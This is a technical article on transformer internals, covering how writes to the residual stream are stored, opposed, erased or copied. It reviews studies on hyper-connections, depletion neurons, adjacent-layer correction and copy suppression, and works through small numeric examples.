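| AltUp | 2d | 2.827 |
| Hyper-connections, 1 stream | d | 2.819 |
| Hyper-connections, 2 streams | 2d | 2.802 |
| Hyper-connections, 4 streams | 4d | 2.781 |
| Hyper-connections, 8 streams | 8d | 2.778 |
| 4 streams, read and mixing weights frozen | 4d | 2.802 |
| 4 streams, write weights frozen | 4d | 2.783 |

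The earlier designs ResiDual and AltUp also widen the stream, but both performed worse than the ordinary model. When the read and mixing weights are frozen, each sublayer reads one fixed stream and the streams never mix. This variant stores as much as the full version with four streams but achieves only 30 per cent of the gain. Going from four streams to eight hardly changes the loss. Storage alone therefore explains little of the improvement, most of which depends on learning which combination of streams each sublayer receives.

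However, learned weights gave no improvement with a single stream, because they could only scale everything already in the stream up or down together. With several streams, a sublayer can weaken some earlier writes relative to others. The effects of extra room and selective access are therefore hard to separate completely. The same is true of Mak and Flanigan's matrix, where a larger stream also has longer keys, which separate messages more cleanly.

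In principle, an ordinary transformer could use its spare directions in the same way. One sublayer would write to a little-used subspace, and later components would either read from that subspace or ignore it. But the later components' read matrices are the same for every token, and training would have to adjust thousands of weights to isolate one sublayer's output. With hyper-connections, a few weights can scale down a whole stream, and those weights can differ from token to token. This may make the separation easier to learn, even if the ordinary stream has room for it.

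More streams may also help a model use its depth. Zhu and colleagues found that the inputs to neighbouring layers were much less similar with hyper-connections than in the ordinary model, so each layer had more influence on what the next one received. Extra width alone would not stop later writes from losing influence as the stream grows in magnitude.

Together with the results of Ramasinghe and colleagues, this makes it unlikely that a shortage of dimensions is the main limit on language models of the sizes tested. A more plausible limit is that an ordinary stream gives every later component the same sum of earlier writes. The best evidence against this view is Mak and Flanigan's experiment with larger streams at fixed model size. Repeating it in models with billions of parameters would show whether larger streams still help at that scale.

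## Do components delete what others have written?

A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component offsets it. Elhage and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that some neurons and heads perform "memory management", reading an earlier component's output and adding its negative. They reasoned that bandwidth is in high demand, so a model would benefit from clearing directions it no longer uses. Clearing could help even when the stream has plenty of width, because leftover features interfere with later reads.

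Elhage and colleagues found only hints of deletion, in two patterns in the weights. Some neurons have nearly opposite read and write directions. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV, the matrix that turns what a head reads into what it writes.

### Neurons that write against what they read

In the four-dimensional example, a neuron wrote (0, 0, 3, 3), changing the stream to (2, 1, 4, 2). A component that reads along r = (0, 0, 1, 1) then gets 6, all of it from the write. Suppose a later neuron also reads along r but writes along −r, so the cosine between its read and write directions is −1. How much of the write it removes depends on its output weights and its bias. The table shows three such neurons acting on the original write and on a write one third as strong.

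| Neuron | What it adds to the stream | A reading of 6 becomes | A reading of 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal | −0.5 · ReLU(r·x) · r | 0 | 0 |
| Partial removal | −0.25 · ReLU(r·x) · r | 3 | 1 |
| Conditional removal | −0.5 · ReLU(r·x − 4) · r | 4 | 2 |

The third neuron only caps the reading at 4. Elhage and colleagues warned that components with opposed weights might delete information only in some cases, and the cosine cannot distinguish between these three neurons. The neurons also reduce whatever lies along r, whether it comes from the embedding, one writer or ten. Because of the ReLU, even the first neuron removes only positive values and would leave a reading of −6 unchanged.

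Normalisation makes exact removal harder. At this token the scale factor s is 2.5, so the first neuron would receive 2.4 instead of 6 and remove only 40 per cent of the write. Output weights 2.5 times larger would fix this, but the neuron would then remove too much at any token with a smaller s.

### Heads with negative eigenvalues

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Suppose a head's W_OV turns r into −r and maps everything orthogonal to r to zero, so r is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1. If the head attends only to the current token, it reads (2, 1, 4, 2) and adds (0, 0, −3, −3), which removes the whole write. With an eigenvalue of −0.5, it would remove half.

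The result also depends on where the head attends. If it gives 60 per cent of its attention to the current token and the rest to an earlier token whose reading along r is 0, it lowers the current token's reading from 6 to 2.4. If it attends only to an earlier token whose reading is 10, the current token's reading becomes 6 − 10 = −4. In that case the head has copied the negative of another token's information instead of deleting the current token's. A negative eigenvalue is therefore a sign of deletion only in a head that attends mainly to the current token. If that attention varies with the text, so does the amount the head deletes.

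### When does cancellation count as erasure?

Opposed weights show that a component could delete something, but it may never be active when there is something to delete. Recorded writes can also cancel without any opposed weights. Suppose a second neuron reads the embedding along (1, 1, 0, 0), just as the writer does, and adds (0, 0, −3, −3). This offsets the write exactly, but the second neuron doesn't read the write. If the writer is removed, it still adds the same vector, whereas a neuron that was deleting the write would change its output.

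| Second neuron | Cosine of its read and write directions | Reading along r | Reading along r with the writer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads along r and removes the signal | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the embedding along (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Reads along r but fires only above 10 | −1 | 6 | 0 |

Only the first neuron erases what was written. Searching for opposed activations would also find the second neuron, and searching for opposed weights would also find the third.

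### An erased head in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, made the conjecture testable by defining erasure in three steps:

1. A component writes to the stream.
2. Later components read the write and use it.
3. An erasing component reads the write and adds its negative.

They studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a width of 512, trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. To track how much of a write b remains in a later stream vector a, they calculated the projection ratio

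PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|².

For the write (0, 0, 3, 3), |b|² is 18. The ratio is 0 before the write, 18/18 = 1 just after it, and 9/18 = 0.5 after another component removes half of it. If a is another component's write instead of the stream, a negative ratio shows how much that component removes. The ratio measures only what lies along b, so if an unrelated component later added (0, 0, 1.5, 1.5), the ratio would return to 1.

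Janiak and colleagues tracked the output of every head and MLP block on 300 random samples of the training data. The most striking case was L0H2, head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero. Its ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell close to 0 in the attention block of layer 2. Six of that block's eight heads consistently counteracted L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of it. The middle half of cases ranged from 70 to 113 per cent, so the heads often left a sizeable part of the output in place or overshot.

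To test for a causal link, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from what the six heads read through their values. The heads' opposition to L0H2 almost disappeared. It would have continued if it had been a coincidence, as with the second neuron in the table above. After the attention block of layer 2, 0.91 of L0H2's write remained, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. The ratio in the altered run fell further after layer 2, so later components seem to help erase the write too.

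A causal link between two components is weaker evidence of deletion without opposed writes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes neurons that oppose a model's verdict in a task about truth, but support it once the researchers ablate a "core neuron". One neuron's contribution was about −2.9 in the intact model, about −0.5 after the ablation and about +3 when they doubled the ablation's strength. The neuron's opposition clearly depends on the core neuron, but these results do not show that the neuron removes anything the core neuron wrote. Janiak and colleagues measured both the dependence and the direction of the writes.

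Erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading, because the method multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix as if no later component had altered it. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method credits L0H2 with raising the logit for "bottom" relative to "top", and it gives the same result when the head's input comes from unrelated text.

This insensitivity to the input also matters for memory management, because it suggests that part of L0H2's write is nearly constant, at least along the directions tested. A constant vector carries no information about the text, so removing it would free little bandwidth. The six heads could also remove such a vector without attending to the current token, since other positions would contain the same vector. Janiak and colleagues do not report where the heads attend. They also did not test the second step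 of their definition, whether any component uses L0H2's output before the heads remove it.

The experiment therefore shows that some heads remove what another head wrote because they read it, but not that the removal serves to free space. It also tested only a single head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues call for further work on other components and model sizes. In Llama 2 7B, a late MLP block similarly cancels the massive activations that an early one wrote, but the opposite signs alone do not show that the later block reads the values it cancels.

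### Enrichment and depletion neurons

Opposed weights are much easier to look for in large models, because the search doesn't require running them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two read vectors, a gate vector g and an input vector r. With output vector w, the neuron adds

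Swish(g·x) · (r·x) · w

to the stream. Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, but it dips slightly below zero for weakly negative z. (Gemma uses a similar function.)

Gerstner and Schütze sorted neurons by the cosines between these vectors, using 0.5 as the cut-off. The sign of cos(g, w) does not matter, because reversing both r and w flips it without changing what the neuron adds. The cosine between g and r only separates typical from atypical members of each class. The table combines the other two cosines and gives the numbers for OLMo-7B.

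| Class | cos(r, w) | Size of cos(g, w) | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 260 (0.1%) |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 847 (0.2%) |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 12,483 (3.5%) |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 23,942 (6.8%) |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 192,377 (54.6%) |

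An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction it detects, and a depletion neuron weakens it. In the conditional classes, the gate reads a different direction, which determines whether the neuron acts. For example, a conditional depletion neuron might have gate weights g = (1, 0, 0, 0), input weights r = (0, 0, 1, 1) and output weights w = −0.25r. At the stream (2, 1, 4, 2), the gate reads 2 and Swish gives 1.76, so the neuron removes 88 per cent of the earlier write along r. If the first coordinate were 0, the neuron would remove nothing. If it were −1, Swish would give −0.27, and the neuron would strengthen the write by 13 per cent.

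In all 12 models, the median of cos(r, w) is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal class, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80 per cent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Conditional enrichment neurons are most concentrated in the first layer of Yi-6B, where they make up 68 per cent of neurons. Conditional depletion neurons are most common in the middle and later layers of some models, peaking at 17 per cent in layer 9 of OLMo-1B's 16 layers. Depletion neurons with an aligned gate mostly appear in the last few layers.

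A negative median means that over half of the neurons in a late layer write partly opposite to the direction they read, but most of these do not reach the cut-off of −0.5. Across OLMo-7B, neurons in the two enrichment classes outnumber those in the two depletion classes by about nine to one. The trend with depth may be specific to gated models. Gerstner and Schütze note that in GPT-2, which has no gates, Gurnee and colleagues found most of the neurons with opposed weights in the earlier layers.

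### What depletion neurons do on real text

Even a neuron beyond the cut-off does more than delete. If its cosine is −0.6, only 36 per cent of the squared length of its write lies against the direction it reads, and the rest is orthogonal to it. Neuron 29.10900 in OLMo-7B (layer 29, neuron 10900), for example, has a cosine of −0.58. Its read vectors detect when the model favours words such as "today" or "nowadays" and disfavours "these". Its weights remove this "minus these" component, which in practice promotes "these" and so suggests another plausible continuation, "these days".

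A depletion neuron can even promote the word we would expect it to suppress. Neuron 31.9634, also in OLMo-7B, has a cosine of −0.85 between its input and output vectors, both of which lie roughly along the direction for "again". Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, recorded its activations on 20 million tokens. Both of its readings were negative 17 per cent of the time. The strongest activations in these cases often came where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, for instance after "once". There the gate's weakly negative reading reversed the neuron's usual effect, so the neuron promoted "again". These activations reached at most 1.58, compared with 5.12 for the neuron's strongest overall, so a list of top examples would not have included them.

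This reversal may also matter for the many enrichment neurons. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that the higher a neuron's cos(r, w), the less often its gate is positive. An enrichment neuron could therefore strengthen a direction on the few tokens where its gate is positive and slightly weaken it on many others. The class proportions reflect what neurons do when their gates are positive, which may differ from their average effect.

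### Most neurons lean against their input

*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) measures this average effect. For each neuron, the paper averages how the activation responds to small changes in the stream on real text, including the effect of normalisation, to get an effective read vector. The dot product of this vector with the neuron's write vector is negative if the neuron tends to counteract what activates it.

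In three training runs of an ungated model with 405 million parameters, 83.2 per cent of neurons had a negative dot product, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons per block with the largest dot products in absolute value, the share was 98.5 per cent. But most neurons oppose their input only weakly. In each block, between 133 and 471 of the 4,096 neurons account for half of the sum of squared dot products.

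By the same measure, neurons' behavior changes with depth differently than the weights alone suggest. In the first blocks of the gated model OLMo-1B, the weights suggest that neurons amplify what they read, but the effective measure does not. In the 405-million-parameter model, the few strongly amplifying neurons are in the last two blocks, and OLMo-1B also has some in its last block. Gerstner and Schütze found the shift from enrichment to depletion in the weights, so it may not describe how the layers' average effects change with depth.

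Training produces the opposition. In smaller models, the strongest neurons became opposed when trained on web pages, stories, news and books, but not on web text with its tokens in random order. When Oh and colleagues reversed the write vectors of opposed neurons, the model's output shifted towards common tokens, so the direction of these writes affects its predictions. They leave open why training favours opposition, and freeing space is only one of the competing explanations.

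An opposed neuron reduces whatever lies along its read direction, whether or not a particular earlier component wrote it, so it is not necessarily an eraser in Janiak and colleagues' sense. But neuron writes do seem to fade. Oh and colleagues compared the effect of a neuron's write on later neurons with the effect it would have if it stayed unchanged. About three fifths of the predicted effect remained after four blocks and about one fifth after twelve, with similar losses for every kind of neuron they distinguished. This looks more like gradual attenuation by many components than removal by a few dedicated ones. To find out which components are responsible, researchers would have to hide individual writes from later neurons and check whether those writes then last longer, as Janiak and colleagues did for L0H2.

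## Why do later layers cancel earlier ones?

In many current models, the layer that most consistently opposes a write is the next one. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats the sum of a layer's attention and MLP outputs as its write, and measures the cosine between the writes of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers' writes had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Writes from layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or pointed in similar directions. The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and is absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

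If two adjacent writes have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 between them means that the later one lowers the earlier one's projection ratio from 1 to 0.8. The component that causes this reduction accounts for only 4 per cent of the later write's squared length, and the rest comes from the component orthogonal to the earlier write.

Most of the opposing updates come from MLP blocks, which tend to write against both the attention block just before them and the previous layer's MLP block. Attention blocks also write against earlier MLP blocks, but their outputs point in similar directions to one another.

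### Comparison with chance

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines for individual tokens and layers form two clusters, around −0.2 and +0.1. Patrawala and colleagues count any cosine below −0.1 as a correction. They compared this cut-off with two null models of the cosines expected if adjacent layers wrote independently. The first draws both vectors at random in 4,096 dimensions. Real writes favour some directions over others, so the second pairs real writes from adjacent layers but takes them from different tokens.

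| Null model | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Distance to −0.1 | Distance to −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0 | 0.016 | 6.4 SD | 12.8 SD |
| Real writes from different tokens | −0.004 | 0.033 | 2.9 SD | 6.0 SD |

The opposition is clearly not accidental, but we can't tell from these comparisons whether one layer responds to the other or both respond to the same earlier signal.

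The pattern develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible in the middle layers after 21 per cent. It then strengthened and spread to more layers. Two OLMo 2 models developed it in the same way.

The number of corrections also depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of adjacent layers, an average of 12.4 pairs showed a correction at line breaks, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had many corrections. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections are more common at tokens whose meaning depends on context.

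Some of the token scores are weaker evidence than they look. "Jul" scored exactly 14 all 100 times it occurred, probably because each of the 100 documents began with the same date line. The marker that opens a text had no corrections, which fits the explanation because no context precedes it. But the first position also has massive activations, which could affect the cosines for unrelated reasons.

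### Scaling the previous layer's write

To test for a direct link, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's write by a factor between 0 and 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to the original write increased nearly linearly with the factor. When they removed the write completely, the cosine between it and the next layer's write became positive, most clearly in the early layers. The next layer therefore tends to write partly in the same direction when it can't read the earlier write, and reading that write causes the opposition.

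Janiak and colleagues found this kind of causal link for the erased head in GELU-4L. Such a link does not mean that the next layer can separate the newest write from the rest of the stream.

The opposition began to weaken at much larger factors, perhaps partly because of normalisation. Once one write dominates the stream, making it larger barely changes the normalised input.

### Which parts of a write the next layer removes

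A cosine of −0.2 could mean that the next layer shrinks the whole write slightly or that it removes some parts and keeps others. Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian to distinguish these cases. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. If the input changes by Δ, the output changes by about JΔ. If JΔ = λΔ, the stream leaves the layer with

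Δ + JΔ = (1 + λ)Δ.

With λ = −1, the layer removes the change completely. With λ = 0, it leaves the change as it is, and with λ = 0.5, it makes the change 50% larger.

Patrawala and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the symmetrised matrix (J + Jᵀ)/2, which determine whether the layer's response points with or against a change. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. They then selected the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer's write was largest. The corresponding eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 in 50 cases with a correction, and around 0 in 50 cases without one.

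The next layer therefore seems to remove some parts of a write and strengthen others. Suppose 40 per cent of a write's squared length lies along directions with eigenvalue −1, another 40 per cent along directions with eigenvalue 0.5, and the rest along directions with eigenvalue 0. The net change along the write is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, the same as if the layer had shrunk the whole write by a fifth. However, the 50 directions contain only a little over 15 per cent of a typical write's squared length, so this analysis doesn't cover most of the write.

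### How a fixed map can look like deletion

A layer's output can point against its input even if the layer doesn't select content to delete. Suppose a layer adds Bx to the stream x, where B is a fixed matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by −1 and the second by 0.5. If the previous layer wrote (3, 1), this layer adds (−3, 0.5) in response, which has a cosine of −0.88 with the write. Doubling the write doubles the response. Such a layer would show negative cosines, a linear response to scaling, and eigenvalues of −1 and 0.5, although it applies the same matrix to every token, whether or not the content is still useful.

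A fixed map could also explain why the opposition stops after one layer. If each layer writes partly along directions that the next layer always clears, nothing remains along those directions for later layers to oppose.

Rotations are another possibility. If a layer turns the signal (1, 0) into (0, 1), it has to add (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.71 with the original signal. Nothing is lost, because a later component can read the signal along the second coordinate. But for a rotation by an angle θ, the symmetrised Jacobian has the eigenvalue

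λ = cos θ − 1,

which is −1 at 90 degrees. Symmetrising discards the part of the matrix that would show where the signal went. A pure rotation can't produce positive eigenvalues, so it doesn't explain the cluster at 0.5, but it could account for some of the negative ones.

| Observation | Selective deletion | Fixed shrinking | Fixed rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next write opposes the previous one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
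| Opposition grows with the previous write | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative eigenvalues after symmetrising | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same Jacobian at every token | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signal readable along another direction | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows would distinguish the three accounts, but Patrawala and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues from different cases, so their results don't show whether a layer always removes the same directions. The differences between tokens don't show this either, because a fixed map also gives different cosines for different inputs.

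Oskin measured how well a fixed linear map can predict what a layer adds to the stream. For each layer, he fitted one matrix that predicts the outgoing stream from the incoming stream and tested it on new positions. The score covers only what the layer adds, because adjacent layers' streams are so similar that a score for the whole stream would be high regardless. Earlier work cited in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* found an almost perfect linear relationship between adjacent layers' streams, but a much weaker one after removing the part carried over from the previous layer.

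In Oskin's GPT-2-style model, the fixed map accounted for 74 per cent of the length of what a typical layer adds, and a rotation alone for 63 per cent. In squared length, the usual measure of explained variance, these shares are about 55 and 40 per cent. When Oskin replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction at the position being tested, the model still chose the same token in a median of 92 per cent of cases.

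The large linear part makes non-selective cancellation plausible, but Oskin reports this measurement for only two models, both based on GPT-2 small. The released GPT-2 models do not show adjacent-layer opposition, so a large fixed part may not be enough to cause it. A better test, which neither study ran, would be to fit the map in Llama 3.1 8B, subtract its prediction from each layer's write, and check whether the remainder still opposes the previous layer.

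### Opposing contributions to a prediction

Cancellation also appears in contributions to the model's output. Oskin calculated how much each neuron, and each of the 64 output channels of each attention head, raises or lowers the logit of the token the model predicts. Across 18 models, the negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. For example, contributions of +8 and −7 would leave a net of +1. In Oskin's main model, the median was twenty times.

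Unrelated writes would also produce a large opposing total. Suppose that model's 46,080 components each contributed either +1 or −1 at random. The negative contributions would add up to about 23,000, but the net would typically be only √46,080 ≈ 215. The opposing total would then be more than 100 times the net. Real contributions differ in size and aren't random, but the calculation shows that a ratio of seven or twenty doesn't require any component to remove what another wrote.

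Oskin also looked for components that specifically suppress rival tokens. He compared positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. At least 95 per cent of the time, the net contribution to the losing token was still positive. Removing the eight strongest contributions against the losing token made it win in 8 to 26 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and would have had the same effect for any other token. The winner usually won because other components promoted it more strongly.

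### Copy suppression and calibration

At least one attention head suppresses particular tokens. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The head's weights implement this for most of the vocabulary. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the weights favour attending to a token over any other when the model is predicting that token and it has occurred before. For 84.7 per cent, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens the head suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

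Oskin's search could easily have missed such a head. His rival tokens didn't have to occur earlier in the text, and removing eight individual channels would leave most of a 64-channel head intact.

Copy suppression may improve calibration, meaning that the model's confidence better matches how often it is right. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, but head 10.7 makes it less so. McDougall and colleagues caution that this may be a side effect. The head might instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads, or to offset a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises when a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models that use separate matrices, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation.

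Calibration plausibly explains some late cancellation, but none of these functions seems to explain adjacent-layer correction well. Head 10.7 is in the second-to-last layer and acts mainly on the output, whereas adjacent-layer correction is strongest in the first two thirds of the network and comes mostly from MLP blocks. GPT-2 also has the copy-suppressing head but not the adjacent-layer pattern.

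### Is self-repair a reason to cancel?

Self-repair means that later components make up for part of the damage from deleting an earlier one, and cancellation produces it automatically. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reads this and adds −0.7x. Deleting the earlier component removes the x and may also remove the −0.7x, in which case the logit falls by only 0.3x.

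The effect can be large. Oskin found that removing the strongest contributors to a prediction lowered the token's logit by only 42 to 50 per cent of their combined contributions. In the two-name task, McDougall and colleagues deleted the three main mover heads and attributed 39 per cent of the resulting self-repair to two copy-suppressing heads, which had less to suppress once the mover heads were gone. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which began to promote the correct name.

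Self-repair is more likely a consequence of cancellation than its purpose, because models normally run with all their components. Dropout is an exception because it randomly sets some values to zero during training, which favors models that can work with missing parts. But according to Patrawala and colleagues, GPT-2 and Phi-3 use dropout after their attention and MLP blocks, and these are the families without adjacent-layer correction. If the correction existed to protect against missing components, we would expect to find it in these families rather than in the others.

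### Control of scale

Layers might also cancel one another to stop the stream from growing. Suppose a layer adds Δ to the stream x and the length should stay the same. Then |x + Δ|² = |x|², which gives

cos(Δ, x) = −|Δ| / (2|x|).

A write 30 per cent as long as the stream needs a cosine of −0.15 with it to leave the stream's length unchanged. Csordás and colleagues found that in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, most layers' writes have a negative cosine with the accumulated stream, and that the cosine abruptly turns positive around the middle. They note that superposition makes it hard to interpret these cosines as erasure, and that a layer can erase one feature while writing another.

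This explanation predicts that layers oppose the stream as a whole, but Patrawala and colleagues found that layers mainly oppose the newest write. They considered a more specific version, in which a layer writes too much because normalisation removes the stream's length from its input, and the next layer cancels the excess. Newer architectures provide some evidence against this version. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output as well as its input, which should make the size of each write more predictable, yet its adjacent layers oppose each other more strongly than those of the first Gemma. OLMo 2 normalises outputs instead of inputs and still shows the pattern. Excess length also wouldn't explain why the next layer strengthens some parts of a write.

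### Is cancellation a by-product of training?

Later layers learn to cancel earlier ones, but the cancellation may have no use beyond correcting errors. All layers train at the same time, and a layer may write unwanted content because its neurons serve several features at once. The next layer could then learn to remove whatever does harm. Each correction would help the current model, though a better arrangement would not need one.

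Patrawala and colleagues point out that the pattern strengthens despite weight decay, the penalty on large weights used in training. Writing something and then removing it requires larger weights than not writing it, so the penalty should discourage doing this needlessly. This is only weak evidence that the correction is useful, since the penalty may be too small to matter. They propose changing the architecture to reduce the correction. If that lowered the loss, it would suggest that the correction results from a limitation of current designs.

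Dropout may be easier to test. It deletes random parts of each block's output during training, so a cancelling write would often be incomplete. That might be why GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern, but the Phi models are unusual in other ways too. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that in Phi-1, the cosine between each layer's write and the stream appears to change with depth in the opposite direction from other models. Training the same model with and without dropout would isolate its effect.

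### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues favour an explanation they call propose-and-reject, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might keep only "million".

This would explain why the next layer removes some parts of a write and strengthens others, and why corrections are more common at numbers and late in a text. It might also explain why steering a model sometimes requires setting a feature to as much as ten times its highest normal value, since the next layer would remove part of a smaller addition.

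But the layer that proposes the candidates also has an attention block, which can already read "1,808" before the MLP block writes anything. The next layer can use information that other positions have computed in the meantime, but it isn't clear why so many decisions would need exactly one more layer. The fixed-map account also fits much of the same evidence. Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test the hypothesis. One test would be to identify the removed features, then change the context so that a rejected candidate becomes correct. If the propose-and-reject account is right, the next layer should no longer remove that candidate.

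### Does cancellation free space?

Patrawala and colleagues find it puzzling that a layer removes what the previous layer has just written, because only the removing layer then has a chance to use it. If layers deleted information to free space, we would expect them to wait until no later component needed it, so some writes would disappear after two layers and others after ten. The information may still be useful, since the removing layer's attention heads can copy it to later positions before its MLP block deletes it.

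Immediate removal makes more sense for errors, because they cause interference for as long as they stay in the stream. This fits both propose-and-reject and the simpler idea that layers remove unwanted side effects of the previous layer's write. Removal would mainly help later layers read the stream more accurately, rather than make room for new features.

To test whether cancellation frees capacity, researchers could train models that differ only in stream width. If layers cancel earlier writes because space is limited, there should be more cancellation in narrower streams, and preventing it should do more damage. Researchers would have to compare opposition with the null model that uses real writes, because cosines between random vectors are also larger in magnitude in a narrower stream. They would also have to rule out fixed rotations, which move information without freeing any dimensions.

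No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest evidence comes from *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), which measured where layers in Qwen2.5 models switch from writing against the accumulated stream to reinforcing it. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, but the 7B model's stream is more than twice as wide. On three benchmarks, the switch came at layers 16, 20 and 19 in the instruction-tuned 1.5B model, and at layers 17, 20 and 18 in the instruction-tuned 7B model. Width seems to make little difference to where the opposition ends, but the models' other matrices also differ in size, and the paper doesn't report how the amount of opposition changes with width.

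Hyper-connections would allow a cleaner comparison, because they add streams while leaving the attention and MLP blocks almost the same size. But a model may not use the extra space. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that one of four streams dominated both reading and writing over many layers. An experiment would have to check that the model spreads its features across the streams before treating unchanged cancellation as evidence that later layers don't cancel earlier ones to free space.

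## Does information stay in the direction where it was written?

Every component only adds to the stream, so a write remains a term in the sum at all later layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to ensure that information is preserved across depth. That is true of the term itself, but later components read only the total. The information they receive depends on whether the written vector survives in the total and whether the same direction still represents the feature. Even if both are true, later components may no longer use the write.

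### A feature that outlives its write

In the four-dimensional example, the writer added (0, 0, 3, 3) and the stream became (2, 1, 4, 2). Suppose a later neuron reads along (0, 0, 1, 1), gets 6, and writes 0.5 · 6 · (1, −1, −1, −1) = (3, −3, −3, −3). The table compares this neuron with one that writes only (3, −3, 0, 0).

| Stage | Stream | Reading along (0, 0, 1, 1) | Reading along (1, −1, 0, 0) |
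|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | (2, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| After the write | (2, 1, 4, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Later neuron copies the signal | (5, −2, 4, 2) | 6 | 7 |
| Later neuron moves the signal | (5, −2, 1, −1) | 0 | 7 |

In the last row, the original write is gone (the projection ratio is 0), but the feature can still be read. A component that reads along (1, −1, 0, 0) gets 7 if the writer fired and 1 if it did not. In the row above, the stream holds the signal in both the original direction and the copy. If all later components read the copy, the original write remains in the stream but is unused.

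Attention heads routinely copy information into new directions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) traces the residual stream through two heads in an idealised model. The stream at one position is then the sum of four token embeddings and four position embeddings. The current token's terms keep their original directions, but the heads' matrices have moved the others into new subspaces. One token's embedding has passed through both heads, so its direction depends on both matrices. A third head could read any of these eight terms. A token therefore has no single direction even within one layer, because its direction also depends on which heads it has passed through.

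### How long does an added direction last?

Oskin measured how well a vector's direction survives in his 12-layer model, which has the GPT-2 small architecture. He added a vector w, a tenth of the stream's typical length, to the stream just before a chosen layer at 10 per cent of token positions. He then recorded the resulting change Δ in the stream after the last layer and calculated the cosine between Δ and w.

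The cosine was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 and between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of direction, for vectors added before layer 11. The latter had only one more layer to pass through, since the layers are numbered from 0. Random directions were the best preserved at every depth. The model usually altered a direction more if its residual stream already varied strongly along that direction.

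The change Δ contains w itself plus everything that later components wrote differently because of w, so a cosine of 0.11 does not mean that 89 per cent of the write is gone. The table shows what various responses would do to a vector w of length 1.

| Response of later components | Projection ratio of w | Cosine between Δ and w |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| −0.9w | 0.1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal to w, length 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
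| −0.9w plus an orthogonal vector of length 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The cosine for early writes could be low because the write is intact but has a large response around it, or because the write is mostly erased and the response is smaller. Oskin favours the first explanation and describes early writes as buried under what follows. But the write itself probably weakens too, as the neuron writes measured by Oh and colleagues did.

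The effects of an early write also spread to other tokens. When Oskin added vectors before layer 0, the typical change at untouched positions was 40 per cent as large as at the positions where he added them. When he added them before layer 11, it was 4 per cent as large.

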